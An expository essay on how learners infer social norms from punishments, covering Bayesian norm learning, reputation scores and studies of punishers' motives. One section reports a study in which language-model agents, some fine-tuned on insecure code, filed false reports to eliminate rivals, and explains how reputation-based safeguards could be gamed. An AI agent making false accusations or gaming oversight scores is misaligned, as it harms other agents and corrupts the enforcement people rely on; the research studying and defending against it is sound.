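The model has three probabilities for signals. Someone notices a violation with probability p_obs, and punishes a violation they have noticed with probability p_sanc. At any step, whatever the agent did, there is also a probability p_pun of a punishment that has nothing to do with the society's norms. Cranefield and colleagues give malice and the punisher's private values as possible reasons. The chance of a signal then depends on whether the step broke the candidate norm:

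| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
| The step does not break it | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

The first cell has two terms because a signal can follow a violation in two ways. Either the agent would have been improperly punished anyway, or it would not have been, but someone noticed the violation and punished it.

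For each candidate norm, the learner keeps updating the odds that the norm holds, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. If there are no norms, no step breaks one, so the bottom row applies to every step. When the learner sees a step that would break the candidate norm, it multiplies the odds by the top cell divided by the cell below it. Each candidate is compared with the no-norms hypothesis, rather than with the other candidates, because candidates can overlap and their probabilities need not add up to one. For example, where a path forks, a ban on one branch has the same effect as a duty to take the other.

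In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set p_pun to 0.01 and the other two probabilities to 0.99. The top left cell is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and one signal multiplies the odds by about 98. Each norm started at odds of 1 to 2, so one signal would raise them to 49 to 1. If p_pun were 0.3, the signal would multiply the odds by only 0.986/0.3, or about 3.3, raising them to about 1.6 to 1. If p_pun is zero, the ratio is infinite, and Li and colleagues built this case into NormGym.

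When a step that would break the norm draws no signal, the learner multiplies the odds by 1 − p_obs × p_sanc, because the factor 1 − p_pun appears in both cells of the right-hand column and cancels. This is about 0.02 with the values from the experiments, so one unpunished violation divides the odds by 50, however common improper punishment is. Where people often punish one another for bad reasons, a learner can therefore learn more from unpunished violations than from punishments. But this works only if enforcers reliably notice and punish violations. If they notice half of all violations and punish half of those they notice, an unpunished violation reduces the odds by just a quarter.

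| Rate of improper punishment | Chance that someone notices and punishes a violation | Effect of a signal on the odds | Effect of no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | × 98 | ÷ 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | × 3.3 | ÷ 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | × 26 | ÷ 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | × 1.6 | ÷ 1.3 |

The violation is also evidence about whether the norm exists. Cranefield and colleagues assume that the learner knows each agent's destination and the routes it could take to get there. Suppose there are four equally good routes, one of which passes through a point that the candidate norm forbids, and agents comply with norms 99% of the time. If an agent takes a permitted route, the odds that the norm exists rise by a third, because an agent complying with the norm would have only three routes to choose from. If the agent takes the forbidden route, those odds are divided by 100.

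In a society this law-abiding, a violation and its punishment together provide almost no evidence, because the violation divides the odds by 100 and the signal multiplies them by 98. The learner would gain more from watching ten agents take permitted routes, which together multiply the odds by about 17. If agents ignore norms 30% of the time, however, the violation reduces the odds only to 0.3 of their former value, and a punished violation multiplies them by about 29 overall.

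### How well the method worked

The tests used a random network of 35 points with seven norms. The learner watched 100 journeys, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. They scored the learner's behaviour instead of its beliefs, because norms with different wording can permit the same routes. *Precision* was the share of the learner's chosen routes that complied with the real norms, and *recall* was the share of permitted routes that it would take.

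Precision started at about 55% without signals and 60% with them. Both measures rose quickly over the first ten journeys and slowly after that. When the researchers raised the rate of non-compliance to 30%, signals made more difference. They improved precision and lowered recall, so the learner broke fewer real norms but also avoided some routes that were allowed, possibly because of improper punishments. (The paper's conclusion credits signals with improving recall instead.)

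Cranefield and colleagues also compared their method with two earlier ones. After 20 journeys at the 30% rate, their method had a precision of 67% and a recall of 85%. The earlier method that relied on signals had 5% and 1%, and the one that relied on what agents avoided had zero for both. The researchers concede that they wrote the test norms in their own method's language, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Precision was typically around 60% across the results as a whole, which means that the learner still broke a norm on about four journeys in ten.

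Later researchers looked for ways to consider more candidate norms. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) explored a large set of hypotheses by random steps, without scoring every one.

A learner could avoid being misled by false sanctions by ignoring sanctions and watching only what people do. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built such agents, which assume that everyone else pursues their own interests while following a shared set of rules. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms about picking apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. It learned most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas systems that learn by trial and error had needed millions.

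But it also picked up many rules that nobody followed. Of the norms it was at least 95% sure of, only about a third were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because it never saw anyone do so. In fact, the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Sanctions can help with this kind of mistake, since people punish others for breaking a nonexistent rule only by accident or from malice.

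### Improper punishment is neither rare nor random

All of the 2016 tests set the rate of improper punishment at 1%. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran one experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that the rate varies enormously among people. Groups of four played ten rounds of a common-good game like those that Willer and colleagues reviewed. Each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could spend tokens to punish them, and each token spent took three from the target.

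In every city, players punished those who had contributed less than they had. But many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in some other places, including Muscat and Athens. In some groups of participants, high contributors received as much punishment as low contributors. An onlooker in those groups would learn almost nothing from the penalties about whether the group had a norm of contributing, because the likelihood ratio of a penalty would be close to 1. The earlier experiments in which players punished free riders came mostly from places where punishing contributors is rare.

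Herrmann and colleagues found that this punishment was often revenge. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, presumably because they suspected those contributors of having punished them. A single value of p_pun cannot represent this pattern because it makes improper penalties equally likely for everyone. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of this punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, so a rate measured in one society could be badly wrong for a learner in another.

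### Judging enforcers by their record

Cranefield and colleagues suggested replacing the single rate with weights based on trust. The learner would discount signals from an agent that often signalled against others with a good reputation, and give more weight to signals from one that signalled against agents with a bad reputation. They left this for future work. An obvious weakness is that an inspector who fined only unpopular vendors would gain credibility from their unpopularity, whether or not the vendors had done anything wrong.

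A safer approach is to check how an enforcer's past accusations turned out. Online marketplaces faced a similar problem with customer ratings, and Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a simple formula for it in *The Beta Reputation System*. A trader with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones gets a score of (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), so seven good reports and one bad give 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail also gave less weight to reports from people with worse reputations.

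Scores like these are open to manipulation. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious shortly before the sale was completed. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other.

### False reports between AI agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied the same problem among language models that can report one another. They built three simulated settings, in which agents wrote advertisements to compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request, or fished in a shared lake whose stock could collapse. All agents received written rules adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising standards. In the initial version, any report permanently removed the accused agent from the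 game, so each agent had unlimited enforcement power.

Half of the agents in each game were bad actors. The researchers made some by fine-tuning a model on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports. They prompted others to win at all costs. Some versions of this prompt also included a hint or an explicit instruction to abuse the reports.

The fine-tuned agents filed false reports against their competitors although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate rivals. In the advertising and chatbot games, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones, but in the fishery the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by the agents' interests. Removing any rival helps in a contest for votes, while someone who shares a lake gains most by removing those who overfish. How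 much an onlooker could trust a report therefore depended on what the reporter stood to gain from it. Agents prompted to win by any means were less selective about whom they reported, and in the fishery their false reports removed most of the players within three rounds.

The researchers then tested several safeguards. In the simplest, called Checked, a small language model examines each report and removes the accused only if the report passes the check. Backfire also removes the reporter if the report fails. Neither keeps a record of past reports, so Checked lets a false accuser try again every round, and Backfire removes an honest agent for one mistake.

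The other two safeguards, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reliability score. In RepVote, if the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score is

(α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*)

An agent's score is the estimate from a Beta-Binomial model, in which α and β work like counts of valid and false reports the agent filed before the game began. With α = 2 and β = 1, a newcomer has a score of 2/3. The system adds up the scores of the agents who report a given target and runs a check when the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. After one valid report and two false ones, an agent's score is 3/6, or 0.50, and it takes two reports from such agents to trigger a check.

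An agent can exploit this formula much as the eBay sellers exploited theirs. If a constant share of its reports is false, its score settles at the share that is valid. As long as fewer than a third are false, it can keep making false accusations indefinitely, and each one will still trigger a check.

EscRepVote closes this gap by making each false report count more than the one before. The first counts as *k* false reports, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, the agent with one valid and two false reports has 3 + 6 = 9 added to its denominator instead of 2, so its score is 3/13, or about 0.23. To get back to 2/3 after ten false reports, an agent needs 20 valid ones under the plain formula and 330 under the escalating one.

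The formula is so severe that the score of any agent that makes false reports at a constant rate eventually falls to zero, however low the rate. This happens even to an honest agent who is wrong one time in twenty, or whose correct reports the checker sometimes rejects by mistake. The effect is small in a game of 15 rounds, but an inspector with a thirty-year career would need a more forgiving formula.

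A reliability score is also different from a likelihood ratio. A score of 0.50 means that about half of an agent's reports hold up, but those reports can still be informative. If only one agent in ten breaks the rules, a report that raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9.

### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested the safeguards with each of four kinds of bad actor in all three games. They measured how well a system removed rule-breakers before compliant agents, on a scale where 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

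| System | Settings in which it did best | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and was never close to chance, but Backfire won more often. Backfire did best in all three games when the prompt explicitly told agents to abuse the reports, and in the chatbot game it scored 6.83 to EscRepVote's 1.83. Backfire did better against these blatant liars because removing them as soon as they lie is quicker, whereas EscRepVote never removes an agent for lying. Under EscRepVote, a false report only reduces the agent's influence, and the system can remove the agent only after someone else reports it for a real violation. Against the fine-tuned agents in the same chatbot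 game, however, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance and worse than having no check, because it removed too many good agents for honest mistakes.

Small differences between these figures probably mean little. When the researchers varied *k* from 1 to 7, the result in one setting went from 4.43 to 3.13, then to 6.61 and back to 3.64. They attribute these swings to chance variation between runs. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect, and the table supports that more modest claim.

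### Five fines from one inspector

Cranefield and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds once for every signal, which is correct only if each improper punishment is a separate accident. Suppose a newcomer to a town wants to know whether it has a rule against selling food without a licence, and that 30% of apparent violations would draw a fine even if there were no rule. Those improper fines might be separate accidents, as the formula assumes, or they might be related.

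In one town, every inspector misreads the by-laws or loses his temper three times in ten, at random. In the other, seven inspectors in ten are honest, and the other three dislike street vendors and fine every one they see. In either town, a single fine from an unknown inspector multiplies the odds that a rule exists by about 3.3.

Five fines from the same inspector are much stronger evidence of a rule in the first town than in the second. In the first town, each fine multiplies the odds of a rule by 3.3, so five multiply them by nearly 400. In the second, the probability of five fines without a rule is still 30%, the probability that this inspector is hostile, so all five together multiply the odds by only about 3.1. A learner that assumes a fixed error rate would multiply the odds by nearly 400 in both towns. In the second town, that figure would be justified only if the fines came from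 five inspectors whose attitudes were independent of one another.

Philosophers of science have debated the same contrast for laboratory instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an unreliable instrument as one that gives answers at random. A second matching result from the same instrument then always adds some support for the hypothesis, because a random device could easily have given a different one. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are far more often biased than random. For example, a misleading correlation calculated twice from the same data comes out the same both times. In his model, a second report from a source that may be biased in this way adds nothing to the first.

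Real enforcers fall somewhere between these extremes, since even a hostile inspector sometimes lets a vendor go. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for this kind of variation by modeling biased instruments that sometimes vary and reliable ones that sometimes err. A long run of identical results should then raise suspicion of bias, because a reliable instrument would probably have erred at some point. Similarly, an inspector who has never let a vendor go may deserve less trust. To work out how much less, a learner has to treat the inspector's motives as a hidden common cause of all his fines and estimate them along with the rule.

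### Accurate enforcement of a bad rule

A reliability score can distinguish the hostile inspector from the honest one only if somebody checks the fines. In Ye and Steinhardt's system, the checker receives the full text of the rules, the accused agent's recent activity and the reason given for the report. It decides whether the agent broke one of the rules, but it cannot add or remove rules.

If the advertising game had a rule that only even-numbered agents may post, an agent that reported every odd-numbered competitor would soon look very trustworthy. After 50 valid reports, its score would be 52/53, or 98%. The score measures how accurately agents apply the stated rules, whether or not those rules are just.

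The fixed error rate has the same gap. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a punishment is improper if it does not respond to one of the society's norms, so a fine correctly issued under an unfair by-law counts as proper. With either method, a learner can at most become certain that a rule is in force, as the library visitor did on finding the notice about drinks. A checker that could identify justified rules could fill the gap, but anyone with access to one could use it directly and wouldn't need to study sanctions.

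Reliability scores also miss selective enforcement, because they count only the reports an agent files. An agent that accurately reports its rivals and ignores the same violations by its friends can have a perfect record. As a possible next step, Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a report against a direct competitor should start from a different prior probability than a report against a distant one. This would require the system to account for who gains from a sanction, which neither the fixed rate nor the reliability score does.

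## Inferring wrongness and the punisher's motives together

A learner that wants to allow for an enforcer's interests usually doesn't know what they are. A newcomer to the town, for example, doesn't know whether its inspector cares about hygiene or about the fines his office keeps. *Joint inference* uses each sanction to update beliefs about both whether the act is wrong and what motivates the enforcer, so a long run of fines can make the inspector seem greedy without making the rule seem much more justified.

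### Ten fines from one inspector

Suppose a learner gives even odds that the ban on selling food without a licence is justified, and thinks the inspector is equally likely to be disinterested or self-interested. When a disinterested inspector comes across an unlicensed vendor, he fines her with probability 0.8 if the ban is justified and 0.1 if it isn't. A self-interested inspector wants the money and fines her with probability 0.9 either way. These invented figures leave four possibilities, each with a starting probability of 25%:

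| Ban | Inspector | Chance of one fine | Probability after one fine | Chance of ten fines in a row | Probability after ten fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | Disinterested | 0.8 | 30% | 0.107 | 13% |
| Justified | Self-interested | 0.9 | 33% | 0.349 | 43% |
| Not justified | Disinterested | 0.1 | 4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Not justified | Self-interested | 0.9 | 33% | 0.349 | 43% |

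If the ban is justified, the chance of a fine is the average of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.85. If it isn't, the chance is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5. One fine therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raises the probability that the ban is justified from 50% to 63%. It also raises the probability that the inspector is self-interested, from 50% to 67%.

If the learner watches the same inspector meet ten unlicensed vendors and fine them all, the likelihood ratio for the whole run is only about 1.3. The probability that the ban is justified is then 57%, lower than after a single fine. The ten fines are mostly evidence of the inspector's self-interest, which now has a probability of about 87%. A learner that treated the fines as independent evidence would raise 1.7 to the tenth power, get a likelihood ratio of about 200, and be more than 99% sure that the ban was justified.

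More fines can leave the ban with less support, because a disinterested inspector enforcing a justified ban would still let one vendor in five go, so an unbroken run of fines fits a self-interested inspector better. If the inspector had fined eight vendors and let two go, the ratio would be about 2.6, twice as high as for ten fines out of ten. With a fixed error rate, every further fine would have increased support for the ban.

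The answer also depends heavily on what the learner thought of the inspector beforehand:

| Starting probability that the inspector is self-interested | Likelihood ratio of one fine | Likelihood ratio of ten fines in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.03 |

### A model of the punisher's choice

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) argue that ordinary onlookers reason in roughly this way, and they tested the idea on about 1,400 people. They use *inverse planning*, a framework in which an observer infers a person's aims from their actions by imagining how someone with certain aims would act. If a colleague walks past three cafés to reach a fourth, an observer concludes that he likes the fourth one a lot.

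In the model, an enforcer, whom Radkani and colleagues call the authority, has caught someone doing something and chooses a response *p*, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly. The observer imagines that the authority scores each response by adding up three kinds of consequence:

U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

U_self is what the authority gains or loses by the response. U_target is what the response does to the person on the receiving end: zero for doing nothing, and more negative the harsher the punishment. U_justice measures how well the response fits the act. The constants α₀ and α₁ put the three terms on a common scale. The other weights are the authority's motives, which the observer cannot see and has to infer:

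| Weight | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α_self | 0 to 1 | How much the authority cares about its own gains and losses |
| α_target | −0.5 to 0.5 | Below zero, a wish to hurt the target; above zero, a wish to protect them; near zero, impartiality |
| α_justice | 0 to 1 | How much the authority cares that the punishment fits the act |

The justice term needs two more formulas:

harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h₀

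U_justice(p) = harshness(p) if harshness(p) is zero or less, and −γ × harshness(p) if it is more than zero

Harshness is positive when the response is too severe for the act and negative when it is too lenient. The researchers estimated the slopes η_w and η_t from people's ratings of how harsh various punishments were. η_w has to be negative because a given punishment looks less harsh the worse the act was. U_justice is zero for a proportionate response and negative for any other, and γ sets how much excessive severity counts compared with excessive leniency.

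Wrongness appears only in the model's justice term. If the authority gives that term no weight, its choice doesn't depend on how wrong the act was, and an observer who knows this can learn nothing about the act from the punishment.

The authority doesn't always pick the response with the highest score. The observer expects it to follow a *softmax* rule, which makes higher-scoring responses more probable:

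P(p | wrongness, motives) ∝ exp(β × U(p))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each response is its figure divided by the total for all the available responses. When β is large, the authority nearly always takes the best option, and when β is zero, it chooses at random.

Finally, the observer reverses the model with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

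This extends the reasoning in the inspector table from two types to a continuous range of motives. The observer considers every combination of wrongness and motives, estimates how probable the punishment would be under each, and shifts belief towards the combinations that made it probable.

Some simple settings show what the weights do. The harm to the target is 0 for doing nothing, 0.5 for a mild punishment and 1 for a harsh one, and harshness is the harm minus the wrongness. Severity and leniency count equally, β is 2, and the authority gains nothing for itself. The justice weight is 1, except for the authority who hardly cares about justice, where it is 0.1.

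| Authority | Chance of harsh punishment if the act is very wrong | Chance if the act is harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial, cares about justice | 67% | 9% | 7.4 |
| Impartial, hardly cares about justice | 37% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Cares about justice, but dislikes the target | 79% | 19% | 4.2 |
| Cares about justice, but is fond of the target | 51% | 4% | 13 |

An authority who is fond of the target punishes less often, so a punishment from that authority is better evidence that the act was wrong. Leniency is better evidence that the act was harmless when it comes from an authority who dislikes the target, favouring harmlessness by 13 to 1, compared with 4.2 to 1 when it comes from a friend. The figures for the authority who dislikes the target would also apply to one who stood to profit from punishing, if the profit mattered as much to that authority as the target's suffering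 does to the hostile one.

Radkani and colleagues' model only has to match how observers imagine an authority chooses punishments, even though real authorities may not use any such formula.

### Just and unjust authorities

People already have opinions about real acts and real authorities, so Radkani and colleagues controlled for this by inventing societies. In one of them, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In Study 1, 358 people each read six such stories. One story described the authority as caring about justice, and another as not particularly caring. Three others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong and not wrong, respectively, and the sixth gave no information about the act or the authority's motives. Participants rated both on seven-point scales, first without knowing how the authority had responded and then again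 for each of the three possible responses.

On average, participants judged an act 0.65 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When they knew nothing about the act but believed that the authority was just, the difference was 1.28 points, and a harsh punishment raised their ratings by 0.61 points more than a mild one. When the authority was unjust, the effect of punishment was 0.59 points smaller. These figures imply that participants still judged punished acts about 0.7 points more wrong in this case, although the researchers write that punishment "failed to communicate wrongness".

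Radkani and Saxe (2023) found the same pattern in *What people learn from punishment*, an earlier and smaller version of the study with 100 participants and no self-interest term in the model. Participants were also much more likely to answer "I don't know" about the act when the authority was not motivated by justice.

When people were already sure whether the act was wrong, they used that knowledge to judge the authority's motives. In the 2025 study, participants who knew that the act was wrong rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more motivated by justice than one who did nothing. Participants who knew that the act was harmless rated an authority who punished it about 1.5 points less motivated by justice than one who did nothing. They also suspected bias against the target when an authority punished a harmless act, and bias in the target's favour when an authority ignored a serious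 wrong.

The researchers tested the model by fitting it to five of the six stories and predicting how beliefs would change in the remaining one, repeating this until each story had been left out once. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias and 0.76 for concern with justice. It was only 0.32 for selfishness, but the authorities in this study had nothing to gain, so there was little change to predict. Regressions that used the harm and gain involved to predict each belief separately did worse on every judgment except selfishness. All of these correlations use averages over many participants, so they show that the model describes the typical response well. Some individuals may still reason quite differently.

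### Allies and competitors

For Study 2, Radkani and colleagues recruited 535 new participants and varied whether the authority was the target's ally, the target's competitor, or had no stated relationship to the target. As the model predicts, participants learned more about wrongness when the response went against the relationship, meaning that an ally punished or a competitor did nothing. The evidence was good when participants read nothing else about the authority or the act (P = 0.0031). It was weaker when they had already read that the authority was just (P = 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold).

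Relationships also change how people interpret other kinds of behaviour. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read stories about people choosing food. They normally inferred that someone wanted a food more if that person had gone to more trouble to eat it, but their inferences about both desire and effort also depended on how close the people in the story were to each other.

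If the town's food inspector fines his own cousin for selling without a licence, that is better evidence for the ban than a fine for a stranger. If he has a long-standing quarrel with a vendor and still leaves her alone, she is probably doing nothing wrong. A learner can use this evidence without knowing how greedy the inspector is, but it does need to know who his relatives and enemies are.

### Gaining from the punishment

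In Study 3, people apparently didn't discount a punishment that benefited the punisher, although the vendor calculation, which depends on the inspector's financial interest, suggests they would. Radkani and colleagues told 361 participants that punishing would leave the authority worse off, better off or unaffected. This information had no detectable effect on how much a punishment changed participants' view of the act (P = 0.89).

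However, the design of Study 3 left very little effect to detect. Every story stated whether the act was wrong, so participants already held firm views, and punishment of any kind moved those views by only 0.17 points on average. The same happens in the vendor example if a learner is already 99% sure that the ban is justified. A fine with a ratio of 1.7 raises that confidence to about 99.4% and a fine with a ratio of 8 raises it to about 99.9%, so the inspector's motives barely affect the conclusion even though they greatly affect the strength of the evidence.

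Participants judged the authority less selfish, and more concerned with justice, the more its choice went against its own interest. The model predicted the judgments of selfishness, except that participants also thought unjust authorities were more selfish whether or not they had gained from the injustice. Some participants evidently didn't accept the stories' descriptions of gains and losses, because their own ratings didn't match them.

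A better test would make people unsure about the act and then vary who profits from the punishment. A 2013 experiment by the economist Erte Xiao came close to this. Onlookers had to work out whether a punished person had lied, and they learned less from the punishment when the punisher made money from it. In *The motive matters*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024) studied a case where everyone could see what the person had done but the rule about it was unclear. They found that punishment reduced the stigma of selfish behaviour when it was for the punisher's own benefit, but not when it was for somebody else's.

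The working paper *Norm-signalling punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) reports on 883 people in groups of three. Player B chose between a communal project, which paid £8 to everyone, and an exclusive project, which paid £12 to B and one other player but only £6 to the third. Before B chose, player A decided whether to attach a £2 fee to the exclusive project for each of the two players who gained from it. With the fee, B would still earn £10 from the exclusive project, compared with £8 from the communal one, so the fee could change a purely selfish player's mind only by changing what seemed right.

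In half of the groups, the exclusive project left out A, so A stood to gain if the fee deterred B. In the other half, it left out player C, and A could protect C only by risking some of A's own money. B faced the same choices and payments in both cases.

Before participants learned they would play as C, the researchers asked them to rate on a five-point scale how appropriate each project was. The stigma of the exclusive project is the rating for the communal project minus the rating for the exclusive one.

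| | Own opinion: no fee | Own opinion: fee | What they thought others would say: no fee | What they thought others would say: fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee could benefit A | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Fee could benefit only C | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 1.41 |

When A could profit, the fee removed more than half of the stigma on both measures. When only C could benefit, so that the punisher had nothing to gain, the fee led participants to expect somewhat more disapproval from others but hardly changed their own opinions of what was right. This resembles the gap between the two inferences a learner can draw from a sanction, one about what the group condemns and the other about what is right.

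Behaviour followed the ratings. When the fee could help only C, the share of B players who chose the communal project rose from 38.5% without a fee to 55.4% with one. When the fee could help A, the share was about 47% with or without a fee, though some players switched in each direction. In this case, 13.4% of players would have chosen the communal project without a fee but switched to the exclusive one because of it, compared with 4.1% when the fee could help only C.

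Discounting a penalty can at most reduce its value as evidence to zero. A fine from the self-interested inspector, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the learner no evidence about the ban. Participants in this experiment went further and judged the selfish choice more favourably once A had tried to penalise it. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that taking the larger sum can look like fair retaliation against someone who uses a penalty to get their own way. If so, the fee changed what kind of act B was choosing, as well as providing evidence about it. It could do this because it came before the choice, whereas a punishment for something already done cannot.

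The two versions of the game also differ in who pays. A's self-serving fee would take £2 from C, who had done nothing, while the fee that protected C would take £2 from A. Participants may have objected to the unfair cost as much as to the motive. The 2024 article reports that the message was somewhat weaker when punishing cost the punisher less, so part of the effect probably comes from what punishers are willing to give up. The experiment is good evidence that self-interested punishers lose moral authority, but it doesn't isolate how much onlookers discount the punishment as evidence.

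Information from a disinterested source can restore some of that weight. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong*, used a game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the investor can ask for half of it back. In some versions, trustees who returned less than half after such a request paid a small penalty. Neither the threat of this penalty nor a message that most people thought trustees ought to return half made trustees return more on its own. The two together did, but only when returning the money was fairly cheap. When it was expensive, combining the threat with a message about what most trustees *did* could backfire, apparently because some trustees thought the penalty was unjustified.

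People who believed someone had punished them out of self-interest or spite reacted with hostility and were less willing to change, according to *Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*, CORDIS's summary of an EU-funded research project.

### Shared evidence and lasting disagreement

If conclusions about a punishment depend on starting beliefs, two people can watch the same punishment and disagree more afterwards than before. Suppose two residents of the inspector's town both give even odds that he is self-interested, but one is 90% sure that the ban on unlicensed selling is justified and the other is 90% sure that it isn't. They see him fine a vendor. The fine has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 for both of them, so their confidence in the ban rises from 90% to 94% and from 10% to 16%, which leaves them almost as far apart as before. They now also disagree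 about the inspector. The supporter of the ban thinks there is a 55% chance that he is self-interested, and the opponent thinks there is an 84% chance.

In Study 4, Radkani and colleagues produced both agreement and disagreement in this way. They told 57 people that daxing was harmful and wrong. They told another 52 nothing about daxing, but said that the authority cared about justice. Everyone then read that the authority had harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. The first group learned from the punishments that the authority cared about justice, and the second learned that daxing was wrong. By the end, the two groups agreed, and their average ratings differed by 0.05 points on whether daxing was wrong and by 0.31 on whether the authority was just.

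The researchers told another 56 people that daxing was harmless and had them read about the same four punishments. Afterwards, this group was 2 points apart from the group told that daxing was wrong. The two groups also differed by 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice, although neither had known anything about the authority at the start. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), a news article about the research, Rebecca Saxe concludes more generally that people who start with different beliefs may not end up agreeing when they share their evidence, even if everyone is rational.

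It is less certain how long such a division would last outside the laboratory. Participants who were told that daxing was harmless heard it from the researchers who invented daxing, and no number of punishments by a fictional stranger should have outweighed that. Few people have such a good source for their views about file-sharing or street food, so repeated punishment might change those views more.

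Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. Participants in Study 1 who scored high on a standard measure of authoritarian attitudes began with a better opinion of the authorities and a worse opinion of the acts. The difference remained after participants read about a harsh punishment for something only somewhat wrong. When the researchers used their model to simulate four more punishments, the difference persisted or grew. Radkani and Saxe also cite a study in which young adults in the early 2000s learned about penalties for sharing music files. When the proposed penalty was more severe, those who had never shared files thought sharing was more unethical, while those who had shared files thought it was less unethical.

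The 2025 experiments found no reversal like the file-sharers'. People who thought daxing was harmless lost respect for the authority, but punishment never made them think better of daxing. Radkani and colleagues explain that in their model this could happen only if observers believed an authority might gain by suppressing conduct that is right. None of the stories suggested this, but people living under a government that jails its critics have good reason to believe it.

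### Language models as judges of motive

A software agent needs starting beliefs about punishers' motives, and its designer might be tempted to ask a language model for them. Research on how these models judge whistleblowers suggests that the answers would be charitable. Whistleblowing is similar to an agent reporting a competitor, since both expose someone to a penalty without imposing it directly.

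In Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models and two groups of people judged a physician who had found out that a colleague was billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either kept quiet or told the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's character across these cases much as people did, so a designer who checked only the moral verdicts would have missed how differently they judged his motives. On a six-point scale, the models rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. Every model thought the physician was more eager to help others when he reported than when he kept quiet, but people did not.

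Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four newer Claude models from Anthropic. They also trained simple classifiers to detect a motive in the internal activity of an open model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. The signal for malice was as weak internally as in the model's ratings, so there was no stronger internal signal that a better question might bring out.

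In a related story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass the colleagues when asked why he acted as he did. At most 1% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish, but 55% to 93% did after Wu and Shi added a sentence giving him a grudge. The model could use evidence of a bad motive when the story included it, but rarely inferred one without it.

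This would matter a good deal for a learner that weighs fines, because lowering the starting probability that the inspector is self-interested from 50% to 10% raises the likelihood ratio of a single fine from 1.7 to 4.5. The human ratings aren't necessarily the right ones to copy. The physician is fictional and has no real motives, so people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers just as easily as the models may be too trusting. Records of what actual enforcers gained from their actions would be a better guide than either set of ratings.

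### Honest mistakes and starting beliefs

A sincere fanatic is a difficult case for the model. In Radkani and colleagues' formulas, the authority's choice depends on how wrong the act is, with no separate term for how wrong the authority *believes* it is. The observer therefore assumes that the authority may be selfish or biased but always knows right from wrong. A judge at a witch trial who took no money, bore no grudge and cared only about justice would count as an excellent source of evidence about wrongness. The formulas would need another unknown, the authority's competence, for an observer to infer that such a judge might be honest but mistaken.

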